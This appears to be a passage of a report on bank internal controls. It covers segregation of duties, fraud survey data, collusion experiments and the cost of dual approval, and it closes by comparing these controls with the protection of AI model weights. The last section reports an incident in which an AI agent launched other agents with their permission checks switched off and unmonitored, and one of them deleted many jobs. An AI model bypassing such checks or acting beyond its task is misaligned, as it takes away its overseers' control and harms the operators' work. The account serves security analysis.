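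In May the FFIEC (2026) proposed moving the rating system in the same direction by tying CAMELS ratings more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's finances. The proposal would end the special consideration that the management score receives in the overall rating (Orrick, *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system*, 2026). Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, objected that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems.

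The FFIEC (2026) announced the final revisions to the CAMELS rating system on 4 December. They keep the six components but focus them on material risks. OCC examiners will use the old system until the OCC adopts the revisions itself, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

The Federal Reserve had already changed its separate ratings for large banking groups in November 2025. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Fed considered about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets well managed, a sharp rise since 2024. Some of those banks may have improved their controls, but the rise is weak evidence of this because a new rating system can raise ratings by itself.

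Letting one person send a wire alone is still imprudent after these changes, and the examiners' procedures on wires and required absences still advise against it. But the changes have weakened the supervisor's ability to make a bank fix the problem before it loses money. The OCC expects to issue fewer MRAs. It acknowledges that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, though it thinks this is unlikely. The rule is only a month old, so there is no record yet to show whether it does.

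### Detailed rules and broad principles

A detailed rule is easy to test. An auditor can check within minutes whether the same board member runs trading and settlement, and the bank cannot argue that its circumstances are special. A principle such as "appropriate segregation" covers products that its drafters did not foresee, but the bank and its examiner can disagree about what is appropriate.

The best evidence against relying on examiners' judgment is their own ratings. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, studied American state-chartered banks, which federal and state supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both used the same rating system. Because the schedule was set in advance, differences between the banks cannot easily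 explain the result.

Other research suggests that examiners' attention is still useful. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention, with similar-sized banks that were not among the largest in their districts. The banks under closer supervision held less risky loans and were no less profitable. The study measured lending risk, not fraud, so it supports active supervision in general rather than any particular control.

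Since 1993, American law has required larger banks to report on their internal controls over financial reporting and to include an outside auditor's opinion. The accounting researchers Jennifer Altamuro and Anne Beatty found in 2010 that the quality of these banks' accounts improved relative to that of exempt banks. For instance, their provisions for bad loans became a better guide to actual losses. This suggests that a general duty can work if someone independent has to vouch for compliance.

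No study appears to have compared the amount of fraud under detailed separation rules with the amount under broad ones. The individual cases show only that a binding rule is not enough to prevent fraud. When Kerviel was hiding his positions at Société Générale, French regulations already required independence between the staff who committed a bank to trades and those who validated them.

Supervisors have to choose between setting specific rules and relying on examiners' judgment, and American banks have complained about the uncertainty that judgment leaves. Some asked the OCC and the FDIC for a published list of prudent practices or a safe harbour for banks that followed it. The agencies refused because they consider prudence a matter for examiners' judgment. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors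 raised a similar objection to the rating proposal because they expected its undefined central term to cause trouble.

Supervisors could sensibly use detailed rules for incompatible powers and principles for the quality of checking. A rule that nobody may release a payment they entered has a clear meaning in any bank, and software can enforce it. A duty to challenge suspicious trades is less clear, and a rule listing the questions staff must ask would mostly produce prepared answers. Supervisors can test that kind of duty better by planting false trades.

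## How much the controls reduce fraud, and when people collude

Supervisors have required these controls for decades with little evidence of how much fraud they prevent. The largest set of figures comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, which asks its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median time before anyone detected the fraud was 12 months.

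### What the fraud examiners reported

ACFE asked whether each victim had any of 18 controls. The table shows six of them:

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Median duration with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 and 18 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 12 and 18 months |
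| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 8 and 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% | 8 and 12 months |
| External audit of accounts | 83% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 and 15 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% | 8 and 12 months |

Organizations with job rotation or mandatory vacation, which the ACFE counts as one control, had a median loss 49% lower than those with neither and found the fraud four months sooner.

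The 18 controls include neither segregation of duties nor dual approval. But the investigators did name the main weakness that contributed to each fraud, which was a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, someone overriding the controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. A missing second approval could count as a lack of controls or a lack of management review. When a lack of controls was the main weakness, the median loss was 43% higher than in the survey as a whole.

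In ACFE's survey, perpetrators who refused to take vacations caused a median loss of $250,000, and their frauds typically lasted at least 18 months. This fits the supervisors' belief that embezzlers need to be at work. But the length of the frauds could also explain the reported refusals, because the perpetrator of a longer fraud has to skip more holidays and colleagues are more likely to notice.

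The median fraud loss rose with the number of perpetrators, from $55,000 for one to $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases.

### Why the differences are not effects

Every organization in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the figures don't measure how many frauds rotation or leave deterred. They also exclude undiscovered frauds, and this omission can make a control look better than it is.

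Suppose two banks each suffer ten frauds, five of $20,000 and five of $200,000. One bank has no mandatory leave and discovers only the large frauds, so its median loss is $200,000. The other requires leave, and stand-ins also find the small frauds, but only after the thefts have ended. Its median loss is $110,000, or 45% lower, although both banks lost the same amount. The bias can also make leave look harmful. If leave deterred only small thefts, the remaining frauds would be larger on average.

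Well-run organizations also tend to adopt many controls together. Victims with a written code of conduct had a median loss 50% lower than those without one, a slightly larger difference than for job rotation and mandatory leave. The code itself is unlikely to have caused that difference. More probably, the 12% of victims without a code also lacked many other controls. If the differences for the five leading controls were separate effects, adopting all five would cut an organization's losses by 97%, which is implausible.

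ACFE usually describes controls as "associated with" lower losses, but in one place it states that they "reduced" losses by more than a third. The first wording is right, because the survey shows only that frauds tend to be smaller and shorter where organizations have a set of controls that includes job rotation and mandatory leave.

The figures on collusion need the same caution, because a second thief does not necessarily double the loss. Owners and executives, who can order subordinates to help, caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Large schemes may also need more people, and investigators may search harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

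### Experiments in which two people decide

Experimenters can avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to decide alone or in pairs. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, did this with 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, accept it and do the briber a favour, or accept it and do nothing. A favour earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and cost the public 24, which came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same players met for ten rounds, so an official who did a favour could hope for another bribe.

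Some bribers faced two officials, either of whom could veto a corrupt deal. If the officials disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute before a final vote.

Officials acting alone completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If the two had decided independently, each with a 25% chance of agreeing, both would have agreed about 6% of the time.

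The veto did little because officials who objected at first often gave way. When each received the full bribe, the two initially disagreed in 32% of transactions, and 73% of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When they split the bribe, 53% of initial disagreements ended that way. Only 12% of the statements in their messages mentioned the harm to others, while 56% discussed how to earn more from the briber. One typical argument was that the bribes would stop if the officials did not cooperate. The main comparison included only 24 single officials and 16 pairs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

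In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) had two people decide together whether to offer a bribe. Deciding in pairs made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the players met repeatedly. Schikora's game was also repeated, so repetition alone does not make pairs more honest. The results may differ because his officials received the bribes, while these pairs had to pay them.

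*Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) tested an arrangement closer to that of a bank's maker and checker, who act in turn instead of voting together. In one game, a citizen offered a bribe and an official could accept it. In another, the official could embezzle money alone, and the citizen would benefit without doing anything. Either form of corruption gave the official and the citizen 20 units each and took 40 from a third person. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to accept an offered bribe than to embezzle alone. Verbel's explanation is that people find corruption easier when they share responsibility for it. If so, a checker may be more willing to complete a theft that someone else has started than to start one.

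The results are more encouraging when the extra person has no share in the proceeds. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues ran a bribery game with 2,506 people in nine countries, including the United States, Germany, China and Kenya. In one version, a monitor could give up 5 points to report a bribe offer. The report had a 50% chance of succeeding, in which case the briber lost 20 points. A purely selfish monitor would never report, but participants offered substantially fewer bribes when there was a monitor.

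Given the payoffs, a moderate fear of being reported could be enough to deter bribery. A briber who offers 10 points, which splits the gain equally with the official, ends up 5 points ahead if the official accepts. A report costs the briber 10 points on average, so the bribe is no longer profitable once the chance of a report exceeds one half. Alysandratos and colleagues found that bribers' beliefs about the monitors explained the decline, even though those beliefs were inaccurate. Bribers thought German monitors were the most likely to report them, but American monitors reported more often.

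These monitors could report a bribe but not block it, so they resemble reconcilers or auditors more than checkers. The contrast with Schikora's officials still suggests that, for approvals, a bank should care at least as much about what the second person could gain as about how many people are involved.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 123 experimental treatments, in which 10,923 people made 87,771 decisions. In one common task, two people roll dice in private and report their numbers one after the other. They earn money only if the numbers match, which would happen one time in six if both were honest. In repeated tasks, people lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased over time. Lying was also more common when it paid more and when it harmed no third party.

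The second player in the dice task is in the checker's position, because that player's report decides whether either player earns anything. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* reports that second players in face-to-face pairs lied more than people playing alone, while first players lied about as often as people playing alone. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* mentions a replication of the original paired dice game that found the same pattern but a smaller effect.

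### How far the games resemble bank approval

A bank's checker has stronger reasons to be honest than the players in these games. She could lose her job and go to prison, and the log records her name. She also gains nothing from a false payment unless the maker has recruited her, whereas most of the games automatically gave both players a share of the profits. Leib and colleagues reviewed tasks that did not punish lying, yet they found less dishonesty in field studies than in laboratories.

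However, the low stakes in these games could make the controls look more effective than they are. Schikora's participants earned at most €25 from their decisions, while a wire operator could steal millions. In the meta-analysis, people lied more when the rewards were higher, but no laboratory can afford to test rewards in the millions.

In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) tested 186 finance professionals and 222 students. Each participant could take any share of the money that 16 strangers had received, once alone and once in a pair that had to agree on the amount. They took 67% on average when alone and 68% in pairs, and pairing had no significant effect in any of 960 analyses of the data. The professionals behaved much like the students after adjustments for differences such as age and gender.

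The rules of that game allowed players to take the money, so neither member of a pair had a rule to enforce. It tested whether two people are less selfish than one, not whether a checker would stop a payment that breaks the rules. A closer test would pay one person a fixed wage to review another's payments and penalize the reviewer for approving a false one. None of these experiments did that. They are better evidence that two people who can influence each other do not decide independently, which matters a great deal when calculating the probability of collusion.

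### The chance that two employees are corrupt

Suppose n employees have access to a payment system, and each has a probability p of being corrupt, meaning willing to steal if the opportunity arises. Assume for now that one employee's honesty has no connection with another's. If one person can send a payment alone, the bank is at risk when at least one employee is corrupt. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

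If two people must act together, the bank is at risk only when at least two are corrupt:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses a p of 1%, which is an assumption for illustration and not an estimate:

| Employees with access | At least one corrupt | At least two corrupt | At least three corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 59.5% | 32.3% |

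Requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 when ten people have access, by a factor of more than four when 50 do, and by less than a third when 200 do. For a bank with 200 authorized employees and a two-person rule, the risk is 59.5%. Reducing the number of authorized employees to 50 would lower it to 8.9%, while requiring a third person would lower it only to 32.3%.

Two corrupt employees also have to handle the same payment. If the software picks checkers at random from 50 employees, a maker with one corrupt colleague will get that colleague on average once in 49 payments. This protection disappears if she can withdraw a payment after seeing who will check it, or wait for a night when her accomplice is the only checker on duty.

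### The risk of approaching an honest colleague

The two employees must first find each other, which is dangerous if most of their colleagues are honest. Suppose exactly two of the 50 are corrupt and neither knows about the other. One of them approaches her m = 49 colleagues in random order, and each honest colleague reports her with probability r. Her chance of reaching the other corrupt employee before anyone reports her is

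[1 − (1 − r)ᵐ] / (mr)

An employee looking for an accomplice has about a 4% chance of success if honest colleagues report half of all approaches, and about a 20% chance if they report only one in ten. If she already knows whom to ask, the risk of being reported disappears.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and 55% of the tips came from employees. A careful thief might therefore test a colleague before proposing a theft, by asking him to approve a small payment without its paperwork as a favour. If he refuses, he may never realize that she was testing him. If he agrees, he has broken a rule himself and has a reason to keep quiet about her next request.

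A fraudster's accomplice might also betray her. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with 378 students in Rome, who played in groups of six for 30 rounds. A player could stay out and earn 2 units, or join a partner in a dice game that rewarded lying. If the two reported the same number, each earned that many units. But if the second player reported exactly one less than the first, the second took the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing. For example, if the first player reported 6, the second could earn 6 by matching it or 11 by reporting 5.

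Information about past behaviour helped dishonest players to cooperate. Second players betrayed their partners in 37% to 39% of pairings when players saw only what their current partner had reported in the previous round. When they could see the previous reports of everyone in the group who had played, betrayal fell to 31%, and the share of pairs in which both players reported 6, the best joint result, rose from about 10% to 39%.

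Colleagues who have shared an office for years know far more about each other than these students did, so it may be easy to find a reliable accomplice in a stable team. This is a reason to draw checkers from different teams, apart from the effects of rotation on lending. The experiment did not measure the risk of approaching an honest colleague, because players could not report each other.

Leib suggested in Scientific American that organizations forgive people who come forward about their part in wrongdoing. If a bank did this, each thief would have to worry that an accomplice might confess first.

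### When one employee's dishonesty is linked to another's

The figures in the table above apply if corrupt employees are scattered at random. Suppose instead that everyone is honest in nine offices out of ten, while bad management in the tenth has left each employee with a 10% chance of being corrupt. Across all offices, the average chance is still 1%. In a randomly chosen office of 50, the chance of at least one corrupt employee falls from 39.5% to 9.9%, because the dishonest people are concentrated in fewer places. But the chance of at least two rises from 8.9% to 9.7%.

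An office with one corrupt employee very probably has another, so a second approver from the same office removes almost none of the risk. An approver drawn at random from all the offices would be corrupt only 1% of the time.

ACFE's figures are weak evidence that one person's dishonesty is linked to another's in practice. Almost half of its cases involved more than one perpetrator, which would be surprising if dishonest people came together only by chance. However, many of the accomplices were suppliers or customers, and bribery by definition needs two people.

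One employee can also corrupt another. Let c be the chance that a corrupt employee persuades an honest partner to take part. The chance that both members of a given pair end up corrupt is

p² + 2p(1 − p)c

With p at 1% and no persuasion, the risk from a pair is 0.01%, one hundredth of the risk from an employee acting alone. If c is 10%, the pair's risk is about 0.2%, so requiring a second person still removes about four fifths of the risk from a single employee. Once c exceeds one half, a pair is riskier than a single employee, whatever the value of p.

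The officials in Schikora's experiment gave way in more than half of disagreements (73% and 53%), which helps explain why his pairs were more corrupt. This is only part of the explanation, because even in their first votes officials in pairs favoured the corrupt deal about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% success rate of those who decided alone.

Few bank employees would be as easy to persuade to steal outright, because they have much more to lose. They may agree more readily when the request comes from a superior or looks like a harmless exception. John Rusnak got an Allfirst employee to stop confirming some of his trades, and told no one they were false. Deception like this needs no second corrupt employee, so the risk of a wrongful payment is higher than the risk of collusion calculated here.

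A bank can make it harder for the maker to persuade the checker by having the checker record a decision before they discuss the payment. If the checker rejects it and later changes her mind, someone outside their team should review the reversal before the money leaves. Honest corrections would take longer, but a maker who persuaded the checker would still have to convince a third person.

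## What the controls cost in staff, time and attention

Controls cost money mainly through staff time. A bank needs enough people to keep duties apart when someone is away, and it has to document and test what they do. Payments wait while a checker reviews them, and a checker with too many payments stops reading carefully. (Job rotation can also lead to worse lending, as it did with the Indian crop loans.)

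### The smallest team that can cover a holiday

Suppose a bank has one person for each of four duties: authorizing payments, recording them, holding the assets and reconciling the records. When one of the four goes on block leave, someone else must take on a second duty that the bank meant to keep separate. To avoid this, the bank needs at least five people, and five are enough only if the fifth can do every job. If each person knows just one job, every post needs its own substitute, and the bank needs eight people.

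Five people can cover planned leave, but not if a colleague falls ill at the same time. Dual control of a vault with two combinations takes two people, so the team needs six to cover one absence. The bank must also change a combination between the two custodians' holidays, or the employee who covers for them will know both.

The order in which staff take leave also matters, because a relief employee who keeps the ledger for two weeks and then covers for the reconciler will check some of her own entries. The bank can avoid this by sending the reconciler on leave first.

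The main cost of the fifth employee is training her in four jobs. She covers for her four colleagues during their block leave, which totals eight weeks a year. For the rest of the year she can do work that conflicts with none of their duties, such as answering customers' questions, so only part of her salary is an extra cost to the bank.

When someone goes on leave from a branch with ten employees, most of the others already hold a duty that conflicts with the vacant one. Suppose the branch has a manager, two loan officers, five tellers, a bookkeeper and a reconciler, and the bookkeeper goes on leave. If the reconciler took over, she would be checking her own entries. A loan officer could record false repayments on loans he had approved, and a teller could hide a shortage in her drawer. The manager can already authorize transactions, so he should not keep the ledger as well. The best choice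 is probably to count one teller's cash, close her drawer and have her keep the ledger for two weeks, if she knows how. The branch then has four tellers to serve the same number of customers.

If the employees of a ten-person branch each take two weeks' leave, one at a time, the branch is one person short for 20 weeks a year, not counting other holidays or sickness. A processing centre with ten people on each duty copes much more easily, because nine colleagues can share the absent person's work.

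### What supervisors accept from small banks

Supervisors allow small banks some less demanding substitutes, such as rotating duties continuously instead of requiring block leave, or having a board member approve wires. Under the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), a chapter of its examination manual, examiners encouraged the board of a bank that did not require two-week leave to review the bank's actual leave policy and exceptions every year. The bank also had to enforce compensating controls strictly.

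The manual describes several controls that need little staff time. Software can require two people to change customer records or remove the hold on a dormant account, and then print a list of the changes for someone who took no part in them. A bank can number its cheques in advance and have an employee from another department account for the missing ones. The FDIC considered automated dual control better than manual procedures if staff used it conscientiously.

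A director who reads such lists for an hour a week spends about 50 hours a year on them, while a new full-time employee works roughly 2,000. But the director may not learn until Friday about a wire sent on Monday. A small bank should therefore require a second approval only for payments it cannot reverse, and rely on later review for entries it can correct.

### The cost of reporting on controls

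The best official figures on compliance costs are for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of American public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2009), which regulates public companies, surveyed finance executives about these costs. After reforms in 2007 simplified the work, the average total annual cost for companies that needed the auditor's opinion fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, and the median fell from $1.19 million to $1.04 million. The companies' own staff time was the largest component and could exceed half of the total.

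GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's opinion between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The sample was too small to represent all public companies. GAO also cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, in which internal compliance costs averaged about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more.

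Both studies found that large companies spend more in total but small ones spend more relative to their size, because some of the work costs about the same at any company. The work may also grow even if the rules don't change. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The member blamed the audit regulator's requirements, but the regulator replied that its standard had not changed since 2007.

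These figures cover far more than the separation of duties, because Section 404 applies to any control that affects the accuracy of the accounts, including controls over how a manufacturer values its unsold goods. The figures also mostly reflect the cost of designing, documenting and testing controls, and probably leave out most of the time employees spend approving payments or covering for absent colleagues. The cost of separating duties could therefore be higher or lower than these figures. GAO found that companies struggle to isolate even their Section 404 costs, because the same staff and software serve other purposes.

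In the SEC survey, 48% of executives thought compliance had improved their company's ability to prevent and detect fraud, but most of those who compared costs with benefits thought the costs were greater. Executives are not neutral judges, since compliance makes work for them while investors receive much of the benefit.

### Queues and tired checkers

A checker who averages three minutes per payment can review 20 an hour. If payments arrive at irregular times and some take longer to check than others, a queue forms well before she reaches that limit. In a standard queueing model, the average time from arrival to approval is 1/(20 − a) hours, where a is the number of payments arriving per hour. That is 12 minutes at 15 payments an hour, 30 minutes at 18, and an hour at 19. To keep the average near 12 minutes, the bank has to pay for a checker who is idle about a quarter of the time.

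If the bank does not hire enough checkers, the easiest way to shorten the queue is to spend less time on each payment. A checker is unlikely to notice any harm from this. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and she reviews 100 a day, she meets an error about once every two weeks, and she may never meet a fraud in her career. So she comes to expect payments to be correct, as Citibank's reviewers presumably also did.

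Hospitals provide better evidence on routine checking than banks do, because researchers can watch nurses and record each check. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. For most medicines, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the dose independently, without the first nurse telling her what to expect.

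Nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only 1% of the doses received an independent check. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something about the dose. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of the errors were minor. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, double-checking had no statistically significant association with errors, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

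When double-checking was optional, nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses with it and 37 without, a statistically significant difference. They may have checked more carefully because they had chosen to. But they were also more likely to ask for a check when they were not multitasking, and the researchers' adjustments may not have fully accounted for such differences.

Each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, this came to about 133 hours a day, or A$2.7 million a year, not counting the time spent looking for a second nurse.

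In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, nurses said they did not repeat the whole check because they lacked time and colleagues, and because they were often checking the same medicine for the same patient. One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A bank employee who approves the same supplier's payment every month could reason the same way.

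Westbrook and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives some evidence that a second person can help. Researchers planted errors in a simulation and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double-checking. The double-checkers found the errors in 33% of cases, compared with 9% for the single-checkers. The trial was small, and most of the double-checkers still missed the errors. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's check. A bank can arrange this more easily than a hospital, by using independent re-keying.

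### How a second reviewer changes the first

An employee who expects someone else to catch his mistakes may take less care. Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how good the second reviewer is. If she catches a share k of the errors, the control does harm only when the first employee's errors rise by a factor of more than

1 / (1 − k)

A checker who catches 90% of errors still reduces the number that get through unless the maker commits ten times as many. If she catches only 10%, an 11% rise in his errors cancels the benefit.

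Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, looked for such effects in 10,568 credit ratings that loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for small businesses. About 77% of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer. The loan officers' pay depended directly or indirectly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' pay did not.

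The loan officers did not appear to put less effort into ratings that someone else would review. They answered "average" to questions about a client's management and prospects about as often as they did for other ratings, and were about as likely to override the computer's rating. But they gave more favourable ratings. On an eight-step scale, roughly one in five ratings that needed approval was a step higher than it would otherwise have been.

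Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of these increases. They were more likely to correct overrides, which loan officers had to justify in writing, than generous answers to the questions. Experienced loan officers relied more on the answers.

Approval also did not make the ratings noticeably better at predicting which clients would default. Clients whom loan officers upgraded were less likely to default, with or without approval, but the credit officers' corrections added no detectable information. This result is tentative because it is based on 161 defaults at two banks. The estimate of inflated ratings is also less certain than the sample size suggests, because most of the banks required approval for nearly all ratings or almost none. At the one bank with many ratings of each kind, the estimate was about half as large and not statistically significant after the researchers accounted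 for the loan officers' experience and gender.

In an earlier dissertation, *Aspects of Stability in the Financial Sector*, Schaller (2013) judged the approval of ratings "clearly inferior" once its cost was included. Schaller also found that loan officers whose proposed ratings approvers had often lowered later proposed more generous ones. Brown and colleagues found no such reaction to the most recent correction.

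These studies give good reason to doubt that a second approval improves a judgement about a client. They provide little evidence about theft, because an approver who does not improve an honest rating may still stop a loan officer from lending to a borrower who does not exist. Brown and colleagues suggest that approval is a poor substitute for rewarding loan officers when their loans are repaid.

### When a second approval pays for itself

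As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank sends 100,000 wires a year, a second approval takes three minutes, and a checker costs $45 an hour. If the checker is idle a quarter of the time, each hour of actual checking costs $60. Each approval then costs $3, and the bank spends $300,000 a year on second approvals.

Without a second approval, there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that an employee steals $20 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The approval prevents 80% of that loss, saving $80,000. One wire in 1,000, or 100 a year, contains an honest mistake that costs the bank $2,000 on average to fix. The checker catches half of these, saving another $100,000. The approval therefore saves $180,000 a year but costs $300,000, a net cost of $120,000.

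The table shows what happens when some of the assumptions change:

| Change | Annual cost | Loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $180,000 | −$120,000 |
| Chance of theft is 1 in 50 | $300,000 | $420,000 | +$120,000 |
| Thief could take $100 million | $300,000 | $500,000 | +$200,000 |
| Checker spends 30 seconds and catches 20% of thefts and 10% of mistakes | $50,000 | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
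| Checker spends ten minutes on each of the 5,000 largest wires only | $50,000 | $81,000 | +$31,000 |

The last row assumes that the software also stops anyone from sending more than $1 million in total without approval. A thief could still take up to $1 million, but the bank avoids most of the larger loss for a sixth of the original cost. Hurried approval of every wire also costs $50,000 but saves half as much.

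The chance of theft matters most and is the hardest figure to estimate. With the other assumptions unchanged, requiring a second approval on every wire pays for itself if the chance is above 1 in 80 a year. If twenty similar banks went without a second approval for ten years, they would expect one theft in total if the chance were 1 in 200 a year, and two or three if it were 1 in 80. Luck could easily account for that difference, so even ten years of results from twenty banks would not show which figure was right.

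The comparison also changes if a theft could destroy the bank. Suppose the bank has only $20 million of capital, and its owners expect future profits worth another $30 million. The theft would then cost them $50 million, so approving every wire would break even at a 1 in 200 chance of theft, the figure assumed at the start.

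## How guarding model weights differs from guarding money

A bank can estimate what a second approval is worth because a theft of $20 million costs it about $20 million. The harm from stolen model weights is harder to estimate, and much of it may fall on people outside the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, focused on weapons when it set its security standard. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a thief could run a model outside the company's monitoring and safeguards, and so get the long, repeated help needed to make a chemical or biological weapon.

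### Stealing a payment and stealing a file

| Question | $5 million sent by wire | A complete copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What does the owner have afterwards? | $5 million less | The same file as before |
| Who notices? | A reconciler that evening, or the customer | Possibly nobody |
| How large is the loss? | The amount sent | The whole model, from a single copy |
| Can the owner undo it? | Sometimes, if the recipient returns the money | No |
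| What must the thief do to hide it? | Often make false entries for months | Nothing, apart from removing traces in the logs |
| Who handles the asset legitimately? | A few authorized employees | Many researchers and automated jobs, all day |

A thief who returns stolen model weights may have kept a copy, and no court can establish that they didn't. Stolen money is often hard to recover, but a thief who returns it no longer has it.

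A company can withdraw access to a model much more easily than it can recover copied weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them send requests to its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's own report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied them, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from using the copy.

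Early detection also helps less with weights than with money. Barings would have saved nearly everything by finding Nick Leeson's losses in 1992. A thief who gets one complete copy of a model's weights has already done most of the damage. A company that discovers the theft the next day can still warn others, look for the thief and protect its next model, but it cannot undo the theft.

A bank can keep its vault shut for most of the day, but an AI developer cannot lock its model's weights away because a computer has to load them before the model can answer anyone. The developer therefore has to distinguish a theft from thousands of legitimate uses that look similar.

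### Which bank controls carry over

Dual control is well suited to protecting model weights because it requires approval before anyone acts. A bank can let a clerk send small payments alone and require a second approval only for large ones. But there is no low-stakes equivalent for a complete copy of the weights, so every request to make one needs a second person's approval.

However, the second person may know less about what they are approving than a bank's checker, who approves one specific payment. A colleague who approves four hours of access to a storage system does not know which commands the researcher will type. The approval covers everything the permission allows until it expires.

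Separation of roles also carries over well to model weights. The person who grants access to the weights should not be someone who uses that access, and neither should control the logs. An engineer who can change the program that loads the weights could make it send a copy elsewhere without requesting access, so changes to that program also need a second person's approval.

Developers can also let people use a model without holding its weights, much as a bank's customers spend money without entering the vault. Many researchers need to run a model or adjust its training, and software can let them do both without seeing the file. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists a possible pilot, from February 2026, in which staff would do all their work with models this way, including research and training. Anthropic chose two other projects that April.

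Counting files does not reveal a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Instead of reconciling balances, a developer can have the storage system record every read of the weights and check that each entry matches an approved request or a registered job. As with a bank's statement from the Federal Reserve, this comparison is most useful if the person under suspicion cannot write to either record. It misses any copy made without going through the storage system, such as by reading a server's memory. The developer can also keep a list of authorized copies and search its systems for others.

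If the developer looks for unusual reads as well as unapproved ones, it will get many false alarms. Suppose legitimate jobs read the weights 10,000 times a day, and the software wrongly flags one read in 1,000. Reviewers then receive ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and must recognize a single theft among them. A bank's reconciler has an easier task, because a missing $5 million leaves a discrepancy in the accounts until somebody explains it.

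Anthropic's October 2024 security plans, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included planting fake model weights as decoys. No legitimate job requires opening a decoy, so there are few false alarms and almost every alert deserves attention. Decoys probably work better against intruders than against employees, who may know which file is real.

An incident at Anthropic shows that a loss is much easier to notice than a copy. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. The agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and none of them was monitored automatically. One deleted a large number of jobs, and ai.rud.is reports that staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. If that agent had only copied files, nothing would have been missing. Anthropic has since added controls that would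 very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems (Frontier Safety Roadmap, 2026). This would be the closest equivalent to a bank's nightly reconciliation, provided the people it monitors cannot switch it off.

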